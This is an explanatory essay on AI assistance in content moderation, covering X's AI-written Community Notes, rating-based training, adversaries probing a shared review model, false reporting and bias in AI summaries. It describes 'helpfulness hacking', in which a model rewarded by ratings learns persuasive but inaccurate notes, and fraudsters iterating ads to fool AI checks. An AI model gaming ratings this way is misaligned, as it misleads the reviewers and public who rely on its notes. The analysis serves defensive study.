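Explanations of wrong answers generally did best when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. Flattery and sympathy did worse in most subjects. With the most effective combination of features, wrong answers scored 0.91 points higher than right ones. But each of the 126 possible combinations of the four features had an average of about 49 judgments of wrong answers and 16 of right ones, so the exact ranking is probably partly luck.

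### From exam questions to review queues

Participants in this experiment didn't have to make any decisions, so the ratings can't show whether someone who rated an answer 4 out of 7 would have acted on it or looked it up. The experiment also had no condition that gave an answer without an explanation, so it isn't clear how much of the trust came from the explanations. The results therefore don't give a value for m_w, the share of violations reviewers miss when the AI is wrong.

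On familiar content, professional reviewers may behave like the participants who relied on their own knowledge, but a new kind of scam is more like the hard questions. The differences between subjects suggest that a weak argument about a policy is easier to spot than a false fact about a shop. This is far from settled, however, because Beck and colleagues found that people were worst at catching errors that depended on understanding a task's rules.

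Although three-quarters of the answers were wrong, participants' average trust fell only from about 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end.

Fan and colleagues assume an attacker who can rewrite the explanation but can't change the answer. A fraudster with a fake shop rarely has that much control. They would need access to the software that delivers the explanations, or would have to plant text that happened to shape the wording in the right way. An insider or a compromised supplier is a more realistic attacker.

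The experiment is more worrying as a picture of ordinary mistakes. The researchers instructed the language model to produce arguments for wrong answers. A review model that reaches a wrong verdict will produce arguments for it without such an instruction, and the reviewer will see much the same thing. A platform could also accidentally make its model more persuasive by training it to write notes that reviewers accept. The closest thing to a public test of this is on X, where AI accounts write background notes and volunteers decide which ones everybody sees.

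### How Community Notes decides what to show

Community Notes lets volunteers attach short, sourced notes to misleading posts on X. Other volunteers rate each note, and X displays it publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Since September 2025, developers have also been able to run AI accounts that write notes, but only people can rate notes.

The AI therefore supplies context and people decide whether to use it, much as in assisted review. The main difference is that the volunteers judge the note, while a platform's reviewer judges the post and may accept the note without checking it.

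Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, set out the core of the rating rule. Volunteers rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X's software then looks for the values that best predict everyone's ratings with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

The first term, μ, is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous a particular volunteer is. The factors f_u and f_n place the volunteer and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the software infers from past ratings. In practice the scale roughly matches political left and right. If the volunteer and the note are on the same side, the product f_u · f_n is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that shared viewpoints can't account for. It serves as the note's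 helpfulness score, and X shows the note if the score is high enough.

An invented example shows how this differs from a vote. Let μ be 0.3, let all volunteers be equally generous, and let f_u be −1 for volunteers on the left and +1 for those on the right. Note A gets 90 ratings from the left, 81 of them "helpful", and 10 from the right, one of them "helpful". Note B gets 50 ratings from each side, with 40 "helpful" on each. The remaining ratings are "not helpful".

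In a simple vote, Note A would win by 82% to 80%. But its average rating is 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. The formula splits these ratings into a viewpoint effect of 0.4 in either direction and a score of 0.2. Note B's ratings don't depend on viewpoint, so its score is 0.5. This scoring method makes it hard for a crowd of like-minded people to push a note through.

The actual calculation also pulls every score toward zero, and a note needs a fair number of ratings to overcome this. A note effectively needs 10 ratings before X can show it and 5 before it can count as unhelpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper from X's own team.

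### The designers' warning

The plan for AI writers came partly from the people who run the program, since three of the researchers who wrote it with Li worked on Community Notes at X. They proposed that people's ratings should also train the AI writers, so the models would learn what volunteers with different views find helpful.

Li and colleagues warned that a model rewarded for high helpfulness scores may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are inaccurate, which they called "helpfulness hacking". They expected the risk to grow with better models, which could assemble solid-looking evidence for almost any claim.

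For example, again with invented numbers, an AI writer submits 100 notes, of which 90 are accurate. Volunteers approve 20% of the accurate notes and 5% of the inaccurate ones, so X shows 18.5 notes on average, and 2.7% of those are wrong. After training on ratings, the writer is no more accurate but much more convincing. Volunteers now approve 25% of its accurate notes and 20% of its inaccurate ones, so X shows 24.5 notes on average, and 8.2% of those are wrong.

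The share of notes that X shows has risen by a third, but the share of shown notes that are wrong has tripled. Anyone following the ratings would count the first change as progress.

### How volunteers rated the AI's notes

*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a 2026 analysis by the US think tank R Street Institute, covers the first seven months, from September 2025 to March 2026. In that time, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, 7.4% of the total.

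| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown publicly | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Waiting for more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status recorded yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Favorable, among notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |

R Street uses the last row as its measure of quality because it leaves out notes that never got a verdict. This measure is reasonable but limited, since only one in five AI notes and about one in eight human notes had a verdict. The two groups also wrote somewhat different kinds of notes. AI accounts can write only about posts they classify as misleading, while nearly 18% of human notes argued that a post was *not* misleading, and such notes may be less likely to win broad approval.

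*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), a field evaluation, compared AI-written and human-written notes on the same X posts. From November 2025 to January 2026, the researchers' own AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People also wrote 1,332 notes on some of these posts. The researchers analyzed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 volunteers.

X showed 13.07% of the AI's notes and 18.02% of the human ones. Timing explains a large part of this raw difference, because AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. The median human note received 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and a note with fewer ratings gets a lower score.

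Li and Bakker corrected for this in two ways. First, they compared individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Volunteers in the political center and on the left rated the AI's notes about 0.10 higher, while those on the right rated them only about 0.01 higher. Second, they recalculated the scores using only volunteers who had rated every note on a post. The AI's notes again scored higher, but only slightly (0.21 to 0.18), and the difference in how many notes would have been shown was no longer statistically significant.

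The reasons volunteers gave are more informative than the scores. When they liked a note, they credited AI notes with good sources more often than human notes (58.2% vs. 51.2%). When they criticized a note, they were less likely to call an AI note argumentative or biased (15.4% vs. 22.3%), but they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human notes (24.0% vs. 22.6%).

So the AI's advantage was in sourcing and tone, which also tended to win trust for wrong answers in the experiment by Fan and colleagues. Good sources and neutral language do make a note better, so this doesn't show that the AI was misleading anyone. The outlets the AI cited were somewhat more reliable than those that people cited, according to the rating site Media Bias/Fact Check and a broader measure that combines six sets of ratings, including that site's. But a note can still misrepresent a reliable outlet, and volunteers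 who reward citations may not open them.

Critics of the AI's notes were also more likely to say that a note was unnecessary (36.6% of cases against 25.7%). The AI sometimes took a joke or an opinion literally and corrected it. R Street found the same pattern across all AI accounts.

### Errors that volunteers caught, and one that spread anyway

Some AI notes were plainly false. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that one bot wrote a note placing a September 2025 incident after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, and another wrote one calling Trump a private citizen. Volunteers rejected both notes.

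That is encouraging, because it shows that the human check catches some errors. But almost anybody could catch these errors from their own knowledge, so they are like the easy questions in the exam experiment. Errors found among rejected notes are also little evidence of how many remain among the approved ones.

In October 2025, another bot proposed a note on an MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston, wrongly claiming that the new footage was from 2017. The note never won approval and was visible only to some users, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a now-deleted post on it. The bot later corrected itself. *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025) reports that the same account had written 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor.

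The volunteers didn't fail, because they never approved the draft note. It did harm because enough people could see it and it looked official. A platform that shows AI notes to thousands of reviewers faces a similar risk, since a leaked note calling someone a likely fraud could do damage whatever the reviewer decides.

### X's own AI writer

In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all the notes X was showing, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. Indicator described the people behind such bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But in September, Miller and colleagues disclosed that X's own system, the Community Writer, had produced 52% of the notes shown in four weeks of June. The Community Writer runs several accounts, so some of the eight contributors were probably X's.

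X still leaves the final decision to volunteers, and its writer has to follow the same submission rules as everyone else's. But the company has now built much of what Li and colleagues described, and predicted ratings guide nearly every stage:

- One of the two models that write notes has special training on what people previously found helpful.
- Each model drafts up to three notes, and the system picks the one that another model expects volunteers to like best.
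- A further model, also trained on Community Notes data, predicts whether the chosen note will succeed and blocks it if the odds are poor.
- After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail.

X also gives every AI writer a daily quota that depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / (all notes counted)

A writer with a hit rate of 10% is allowed to publish up to 50 notes a day, while one with a hit rate of 20% is allowed up to 500. This tenfold increase gives writers a strong incentive to write whatever volunteers approve of.

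X's writer has safeguards that bear on accuracy. Its models search the web and can decline to write a note if they find too little evidence. If a post contains images or video, another model compares them with screenshots of the cited sources. New AI writers must also show that at least 95% of their links work. But Miller and colleagues report ratings, views and speed, and give no figure for how many of the notes are true.

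The automatic deletions make it harder to compare X's writer with human writers. A note that X's writer withdraws early never receives an unfavorable verdict, so measures like R Street's 88.8% exclude it. Miller and colleagues account for this by counting deleted notes as low-quality. It isn't clear how much deletions affected R Street's figures, which end in March.

Mistakes in notes may also soon reach more people. In July 2026, Musk announced that X would send a direct message to everyone who had interacted with a post that later received a correction, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). He gave no date for the change. The messages would help people who missed an accurate note, but they would also spread the errors in an inaccurate one.

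### Too few people to rate the notes

Li and colleagues also predicted that AI writers could overwhelm the volunteers who rate notes. Raters were already in short supply, and about 87% of notes never reach a verdict, according to *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026) by Renée DiResta, a longtime researcher of election rumors who now runs an AI note writer. AI accounts can add notes much faster than X can find people to rate them.

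So far, AI notes have required less volunteer time per note shown than human notes. R Street Institute calculated that X collected 304 ratings for each AI note it showed, compared with 908 for each human note. In June, X's writer produced more than half of the notes shown but accounted for 22% of the ratings. But volunteers marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in the seven months R Street studied. At R Street's estimate of a minute and a half per rating, that is about 6,900 hours of unpaid work.

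Part of the saving comes from deleting notes early. X's system can delete a note after three or four ratings if it predicts with high confidence that the note will fail, and it applies a lower threshold from the fifth rating on. This gives the first few volunteers a lot of influence. The system could delete a true but unwelcome note before anyone with a different view has seen it, although its model accounts for the early raters' viewpoints.

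A second form of AI writing depends even more on volunteers. In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note and then revises it in response to people's ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to early May. Volunteers found the notes more helpful after revision, but only 1.8% reached the public, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human ones.

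The main obstacle seems to be a lack of ratings. Half of the collaborative notes had five or fewer raters across all versions, and only about 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. The low figure doesn't prove that the notes are low quality, especially since three-quarters of the posts had no other kind of note proposed.

Collaborative Notes also create a new trust boundary, because the AI reads suggestions from strangers. De and colleagues found that 48.8% of suggestions contained nothing verifiable. The system adopted 1.2% of suggestions that only expressed a value judgment and 37.7% of those that criticized a source. That pattern is sensible, but the researchers didn't test whether someone could get a false claim into a note by presenting it as a correction.

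### Why high ratings do not establish accuracy

Ratings do carry some information about accuracy. Volunteers can open the sources and mark a note as incorrect, and a false note would need approval from people with different politics. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study, led by Matthew Allen, which found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

However, people wrote those notes before X admitted AI writers. The link between helpfulness and accuracy may have held because the average volunteer couldn't write a convincing false note, or had no reason to. A system that X trains and selects on ratings could weaken that link. Nobody has published a measurement that would show whether the link still holds.

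The rating rule is particularly good at filtering out errors that appeal to one political side. It is much less effective against mistakes that people on both sides would make, such as a wrong date for an obscure video. If none of the volunteers know the subject, they all depend on the same note and the same sources, so agreement among ten of them adds little evidence that the note is correct. Of the posts with a note shown in June, 42% had only AI notes proposed, so raters had no human version to compare. Miller and colleagues take the absence of human notes to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied, but some may never have looked into the matter.

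Some true notes also fail to get approved. DiResta's bot gets good ratings for notes on harmless topics such as the causes of body odor, but its notes explaining that COVID vaccines are safe or that ivermectin doesn't cure cancer get a hostile reception. When a false story spread that the politician James Talarico had been in a mental institution, people and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most popular posts, and about 2% had been approved when DiResta checked. She began writing about health partly to raise her bot's output, since the approval rate limits how many notes a bot can publish. A high approval rate may therefore mean that a writer has chosen easy subjects.

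To measure the notes' accuracy, fact-checkers would need to draw a random sample and verify each claim against the original evidence, without knowing who wrote the note or how volunteers had rated it. The sample should include rejected and undecided notes as well as shown ones. With only shown notes, fact-checkers could estimate how often X shows something false, but not whether the ratings help separate true notes from false ones.

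Such a study would be manageable in size. If 3% of shown human notes and 5% of shown AI notes were wrong, fact-checkers would need to examine about 1,500 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. X's AI writer alone had notes shown on roughly 3,600 posts in four weeks of June. The check would have to be repeated as X retrains its models, because a writer that was accurate in one version could be convincing but inaccurate in the next.

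A platform that gives its reviewers AI notes faces the same problem with fewer protections. Often a single reviewer reads the note under time pressure, and nobody with an opposing view has to agree. If the platform counts a note as a success whenever the reviewer follows it, a wrong note that fools the reviewer also counts as a success, and training on that record would reward the model for writing more notes like it.

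## How adversaries learn to exploit the assistance

The fraudster behind the tent shop can learn from past approvals, just as a model trained on reviewers' decisions does. The fraudster submits an ad, sees what happens, changes something and submits again, learning a little more each time about what gets through. With AI assistance, every submission goes through the same model, so what the fraudster learns from one reviewer's decision may also work on the next reviewer.

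### What an outsider can observe

The fraudster never sees the AI's note and has to infer its effect from what the platform reveals.

| What an outsider sees | What it can reveal about the assistance |
|---|---|
| Approval or removal | Whether the AI and the reviewer together accepted this version, but not which of them made the decisive judgment |
| Delay | Possibly whether a person looked at the item, though a long queue also causes delays |
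| Stated reasons | Which rule the platform applied, and sometimes whether software found the item |
| Appeal results | Whether a second look changed the decision, and which arguments came before a reversal |
| Published rules | The standard the AI is supposed to apply, but not where it makes mistakes |
| Openly available safety models | How a similar model might judge the item |

Open models differ from the other sources because the platform can't see anyone using them. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists several safety tools that the company has released publicly, including Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, which detects known prompt injections. An outsider can run such a tool thousands of times without submitting anything to a platform. This helps an adversary only if the platform's own model makes similar mistakes. Public release also lets smaller platforms protect themselves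 and researchers find flaws, and those benefits would be lost if the tools were kept private.

### Strategic classification

A school might notice that pupils with many books at home do well, and start admitting applicants on that basis. Parents could then buy many books that no one reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to illustrate how a rule that predicts well may stop working once people respond to it.

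They model the problem as a game in which the platform moves first. It commits to a classifier f, which gives every item either +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). A person with item x can then submit a different version y, at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the version with the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection in these units. A person whose original item would fail therefore looks for the cheapest version that passes, and submits it if the change costs less than 2. The platform's score depends on whether its decision is right for the original item, because tidying a scam's page doesn't make it legitimate.

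The platform can anticipate this response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a checker scores shops from 0 to 100. Every honest shop scores at least 60, and every scam scores less. Faking one extra point costs $10, and approval is worth $200. If the platform accepts shops at 60, any scam that starts above 40 can profitably fake enough points to be approved. If the platform raises the threshold to 80, no scam can do so profitably.

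But honest shops that score between 60 and 80 now have to spend up to $200 to get the approval they already deserve. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) call this cost the social burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. A small shop with little money for a polished page could easily be among those that pay it.

It is better to judge items by features that are hard to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of how much a spammer would lose by making each change. A spammer would lose a lot by removing a link to malware, for example, because the link is the purpose of the message. Their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers adapted only a little and the estimates were significantly wrong. The method still requires these losses to have a fairly convenient mathematical form,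 because without that restriction even finding a nearly optimal rule is computationally intractable in the worst case.

### When a reviewer partly follows the model

In the game above, fooling the classifier guarantees acceptance. In assisted review, it only improves the odds. With the miss rates used earlier, a violating ad gets past the reviewer with probability m_r when the AI is right and m_w when it is wrong. If approval is worth V to the fraudster, a change that fools the AI is worth making when

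c < (m_w − m_r) · V

Setting m_w to 1 and m_r to 0 gives the original game, in which the reviewer always follows the AI. If the reviewer's decisions don't depend on the AI, the right-hand side is zero, so an adversary gains nothing by fooling the AI.

With the earlier invented rates of 50% and 8%, and an approval worth $1,000, the fraudster could profitably spend up to $420 on fooling the AI. If reviewers missed only 25% of the AI's errors, that limit would fall to $170. Better checking by reviewers therefore reduces both the incentive to attack the AI and the success rate of each attack.

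The formula assumes that the change affects only the AI. The change would be worth less if it also made the ad look strange to a person, and more if it also deceived the reviewer.

### Repeated attempts against a shared model

Persistence helps an adversary even in unaided review. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

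A reviewer who stops nine in ten violating ads offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 22 succeeds is about 90%.

Now suppose the platform adds AI assistance that leaves each new version of the ad with the same 10% chance of approval. Each version has a 20% chance of fooling the AI. Reviewers approve half of the versions that fool the AI and reject all the others. Ten different versions still give the fraudster a 65% chance of at least one approval, but the assistance greatly changes what happens afterward.

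| Invented example | Unaided review | Assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new version gets through | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one approval from ten versions | 65% | 65% |
| Expected approvals from 100 copies of a version that got through once | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that a rejected version gets through unchanged on a second try | 10% | about 6% |

In unaided review, the first approval was luck with one reviewer, and the next reviewer is as likely as ever to reject the ad. In assisted review, the approval means the adversary has found a version that fools the AI, and every reviewer who sees the resulting note has a 50% chance of missing the violation. New versions succeed at the same average rate in both cases, but with assistance the successes cluster in particular versions, which benefits an adversary who can choose which versions to repeat.

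The fraudster can learn which versions fool the AI without seeing its verdict. If reviewers missed 8% of versions when the AI was right, a single approval would imply a 61% chance that the version had fooled the AI. A second approval of the same version would raise that chance to 91%.

The example exaggerates the contrast somewhat. Unaided reviewers share training and policies, so a version that deceives one is more likely than average to deceive another. Platforms can also detect exact copies fairly easily, and a model may not give the same answer every time. A shared model is also much faster to correct, because a correction reaches every reviewer at once, while retraining thousands of people takes much longer. The clustering does most damage between the first approval and that correction.

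### What platforms have observed

Adversaries adapt to enforcement. Operators of sites imitating parcel-delivery pages in Taiwan registered slightly altered web addresses as quickly as older ones stopped working, and Meta blocked more than 10,000 of these addresses. When better detection helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%, scammers increasingly posed as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers instead. A network aimed at France and several African countries built an audience with patriotic ads that avoided Meta's rules on political advertising, then showed that audience political posts.

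Some of Meta's evidence shows people adapting directly to an AI system. Users who wanted its chatbot to write malicious code kept trying new ways around its refusals in the same session. Many had little technical skill, but they could see each refusal immediately, which makes a chatbot much easier to learn from than a review queue.

OpenAI has found similar intentions among people running influence campaigns. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a document that operators at a probable Chinese technology contractor uploaded to ChatGPT. The document included plans for social media accounts designed to evade platforms' detection systems.

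Neither these cases nor the scam page with 24 attempts to fool an AI ad checker shows an adversary using approvals and removals to learn how an AI's notes affect human reviewers. That step is a prediction, though it follows fairly naturally from the observed behavior. A platform would have trouble detecting it, because exploiting the notes and exploiting tired reviewers would produce similar submissions.

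A fully automated version of the loop is also mostly a prediction. Meta had not yet seen threat actors use AI agents extensively at scale, and found that scams still needed people at several stages, especially for moving money. That need limits a whole scam more than it limits submitting ads repeatedly. An agent that could write a new version of an ad after every rejection would make each attempt less work, even if a person still had to collect the money.

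### False reports and machine-written appeals

What adversaries learn can also help them get permitted content removed. Meta uses the term "mass reporting" for coordinated campaigns of false reports. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. Its members filed hundreds, sometimes thousands, of complaints against their targets, mainly through real and duplicate accounts. JURIST's *Meta announces removal of three state-linked fake account networks* (2023) reports that a network linked to Bolivia's government and ruling party ran a similar campaign against opposition figures.

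OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement edited reports on a large campaign against dissidents. According to those reports, operators posted abusive replies to a dissident on X, provoked him into arguing, and then filed thousands of complaints about his answers. The user also suggested that some false complaints included AI-generated "screenshots" as evidence. According to another update, operators had sent forged US county court papers to an unnamed platform to try to get content removed, but did not follow through.

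OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the thousands of complaints. It found that X had restricted the dissident's account as of November 2025, which fits the user's claim but doesn't show why X restricted it. The user may also have exaggerated successes to impress superiors. Still, the documents are good evidence that an organized group saw false reports, fabricated evidence and automated enforcement as useful weapons.

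An AI summary that hides the similarity between false complaints can make fraud seem much more likely than it is. Suppose 10% of shops in a queue are fraudulent, and a complaint of non-delivery is three times as likely for a fraudulent shop as for an honest one. Ten independent complaints would make fraud almost certain. If one person wrote all ten, they would count as evidence for no more than one complaint, and the chance of fraud would be at most 25%. A summary that attributes the complaints to "ten customers" presents the second case as if it were the first.

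A language model can also write ten complaints that differ in detail and style, so that even the originals don't sound alike. No published threat report appears to document such a campaign distorting an AI summary and thereby misleading a reviewer, so this danger is still a prediction too. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* recommends verifying user reports before they influence decisions. For the summary, the important check is whether the reports come from people who are unrelated to each other but have some connection to the shop.

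Appeals will soon carry more user-supplied text as well. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, Meta has four months to add a text box to appeals and let users attach up to three files. It must also let users reach its tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks, instead of the previous 11 to 20.

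These changes should help many honest users, who previously couldn't explain why they were appealing or provide evidence. They also give dishonest users a new place to put false claims and fabricated documents. If an AI condenses the appeal for a reviewer, it could reduce a forged letter of permission to the statement that the user "provided proof of permission". The reviewer would have to open the attachment to notice that the user had written the letter.

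### Explaining decisions and giving adversaries feedback

Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022), a platform that removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account for breaking its rules must send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must identify the rule, the facts behind the decision, any use of automated means and the ways to challenge the result. The platform must send it no later than the date the restriction begins.

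The article doesn't explicitly require a platform to disclose an AI's score or the note a reviewer saw. But the platform may have relied on facts in that note, and those are often what a fraudster would most like to know.

Danny Mekić's dispute with X shows why users need to know the reasons for moderation decisions. In October 2023 Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, reposted a news item about criticism of EU plans to combat child sexual abuse material. NL Times reports that his account then became invisible to other users without notice. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, he learned in January 2024 that X had wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation. A reviewer who knew that the post was about legislation could have corrected the mistake quickly, but Mekić couldn't point this out until he knew why X had restricted his account.

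An Amsterdam court ruled in his favor in July 2024. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes it as apparently the first ruling under Article 17 on shadow banning, which means hiding a user's posts without telling them. Explanations also help people report errors to the platform, including errors that an AI has repeated across many reviewers.

Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) argues against the requirement, calling it ridiculous that sites must explain themselves to trolls and warning that the ruling appears to outlaw covert action against malicious users. Covert action is attractive because adversaries who don't know that an attempt failed have no reason to change their approach. X made a related argument when Mekić sought his data, claiming that disclosure could expose its internal scoring system, but it lost on appeal.

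The danger is real, but secrecy protects less than it may seem to. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier can leak, and outsiders can often learn it from outcomes. An organized adversary sees outcomes across many accounts, while an honest user sees only one and has no practical way to experiment, so a statement of reasons gives the honest user proportionally more information.

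A precise explanation of why content was rejected can help an adversary adapt faster. If any one of five features could have caused the rejection, an adversary who changes them one at a time needs three tries on average to find the right one. With a precise explanation, they need only one. How much this matters depends on how hard the feature is to change. A platform can safely tell a fraudster that their shop has no verifiable business registration, because getting one is hard, but a list of suspicious words would be easy to work around.

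The Act also has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which covers manipulation with bots or fake accounts. A network of fake shops would probably qualify, but a single tent ad might not, and a covert political campaign often wouldn't count as "commercial". The exception also relies on the platform's judgment, so an honest seller wrongly classified as part of a scam network could lose the explanation needed to correct the error.

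Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires platforms to tell people who file reports what they decided and whether they used automated processing. A genuine victim needs this information to decide whether to appeal, but a malicious competitor can use it to learn whether a false complaint worked.

### Slowing the loop

Limiting repeated submissions is the simplest remedy. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, a limit of three attempts reduces the chance of at least one success from 65% with ten attempts to 27%. But four accounts with three attempts each would raise it to 72%. Large operations can get many accounts. Meta removed about 575,000 that someone had mass-produced and apparently stored for later use. A strict limit would also hurt honest advertisers who are trying to fix an ad after a vague rejection.

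The limit therefore needs to apply to the person or group behind the accounts. The European Commission preliminarily found that the shopping platform Temu penalized individual stores, so a trader who lost one could keep selling through others, according to Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta's *Security* page describes the opposite approach of removing an entire adversarial network to make it harder for the network to return.

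Linking attempts also makes a lucky approval less valuable. A reviewer who sees the tent ad alone may find it plausible, but probably wouldn't after learning that nine related versions had failed that week. The platform can supply this history from its own records. The links have to be accurate, though, because honest businesses may share an advertising agency, a payment service or a device, and a wrong link could give one of them somebody else's bad record.

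Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to warn people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded complaints, and then to stop processing their complaints for a time. A complaint is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see that without any substantive analysis. A polished complaint with a fabricated screenshot may not meet that test, and a thousand people who each file one false complaint may not count as frequent offenders. Linking the complaints could reveal coordination that no single complaint shows.

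Sending related attempts to different reviewers makes it harder to exploit one person's blind spot, but it does little to protect against a shared model's blind spot if all the reviewers see the same note. In the earlier example, sending a random 20 of the 100 copies to unaided reviewers would reduce the expected number of approvals from 50 to 42. More usefully, unaided reviewers would reject about 18 of their 20 copies while assisted reviewers would reject only half of theirs, which would be strong evidence that the assistance was causing the misses. The platform can make this comparison only if it knows that the copies are related, because no single reviewer sees the pattern when the copies are spread out.

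Platforms can also delay or simplify the signals they send. They could withhold scores, and explain the broken rule and the main facts without listing every clue. Article 17 leaves some room for simplification, since it requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". It leaves much less room for delay once a restriction has begun. A platform could instead postpone the restriction while it investigates, then remove a whole network at once. This would reveal less about how it detected each account, but during the investigation people would keep paying for tents that never arrive.

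## Bias in the added signals and in the records they leave

Even when every statement in an AI note is true, the choice of facts, their order and the wording of a score can push reviewers toward one decision. Some people's language is also harder for the AI to read, so its notes on their posts are less reliable.

### Two true summaries of one post

Suppose someone writes in a neighborhood group: "Dan Harker, the roofer with the white van, is back on Mill Lane. He took my mother's deposit and never came. Don't open the door. If he turns up at yours, make him sorry he did." Three neighbors reply that they also paid Harker for work he never did. The poster's account is nine years old and has about 4,000 posts, two of which the platform removed for harassment in the account's first year. The relevant rule forbids threats against private individuals.

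An AI could summarize the case in either of these ways:

- "The account has two earlier removals for harassment. The post names a private individual, describes his van and urges readers to make him sorry if he comes to their homes."
- "The post warns neighbors about a roofer who allegedly took a deposit and never did the work. Three people reply with similar complaints. The author, a member for nine years, advises readers not to open the door."

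A reviewer who read only the first summary would probably remove the post, and one who read only the second would probably leave it up, even though each claim in both summaries would pass a check against its source. The first summary omits the deposit and the replies, while the second omits the closing sentence, the only part that might break the rule. The first also opens with the removals, so the reviewer reads the rest as the work of a known harasser. The user's history would sound much milder if the summary said "two removals in 4,000 posts, both eight years ago" instead of "two removals".

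Scores have the same problem. In a queue where one item in ten breaks a rule, an item with a 30% chance of violating can be described as "probably permitted" or as "three times as likely to violate as the average item". Both descriptions come from the same calculation, but a reviewer who sees only the first gets quite different advice from one who sees only the second.

Leaving out context also affects the decision, so showing less of it doesn't solve the problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which people who were told a tweet's likely dialect before judging it were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Knowing the dialect probably made their judgments fairer by helping them tell a way of speaking from an insult.

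The model that writes the note may also react to facts about the author. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short texts on political and health topics. Each model rated every text once with no author named and nine times with different attributions, for 192,000 ratings in all. All four models agreed less with the same texts when they were attributed to "a person from China".

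Agreement fell by about 6 points on average for DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, and by about 24 points on international politics. Its agreement with one text supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%. These figures measure agreement with a text, not judgments about whether it breaks a rule, and newer models may react differently. But if a moderation model knows an account's country, the reviewer, who sees only the finished note, can't tell whether the country affected it.

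### An experiment on disputes with merchants

*Power Echoes* tested how small additions to a statement affect people judging disputes, with and without advice. The researchers took 100 real disputes between consumers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review platform. They made altered versions, usually by adding one element to one side's statement, such as an appeal to a platform rule or a threat to complain. Fifty volunteers judged 70 disputes each on a five-point scale from strong support for the merchant to strong support for the consumer. Half also saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

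Without suggestions, five of the ten kinds of alteration moved participants significantly toward the merchant, the stronger party. Threats and offers of compensation had this effect whichever side made them. One participant explained that a merchant's threat seemed official, while a consumer's seemed like an expression of emotion.

The table gives the size of the shift toward the merchant in standard deviations. For a direct comparison of the two groups' choices, the last column gives the p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if the suggestions had no effect.

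| Added element | Shift without suggestions | Shift with suggestions | p-value, groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of punishment | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.014 |
| Offer of compensation | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.107 |
| Extra length | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.309 |
| Technical language | 0.24 | 0.13 (not significant) | 0.509 |
| Appeal to a platform rule | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.602 |
| Link to an outside authority | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.31 | 0.916 |

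The researchers conclude that the suggestions reduced the first four biases, amplified the fifth and introduced the sixth. In interviews, some participants said they trusted a rule or link more because they assumed the AI had checked it. Assistance could plausibly strengthen a bias in this way.

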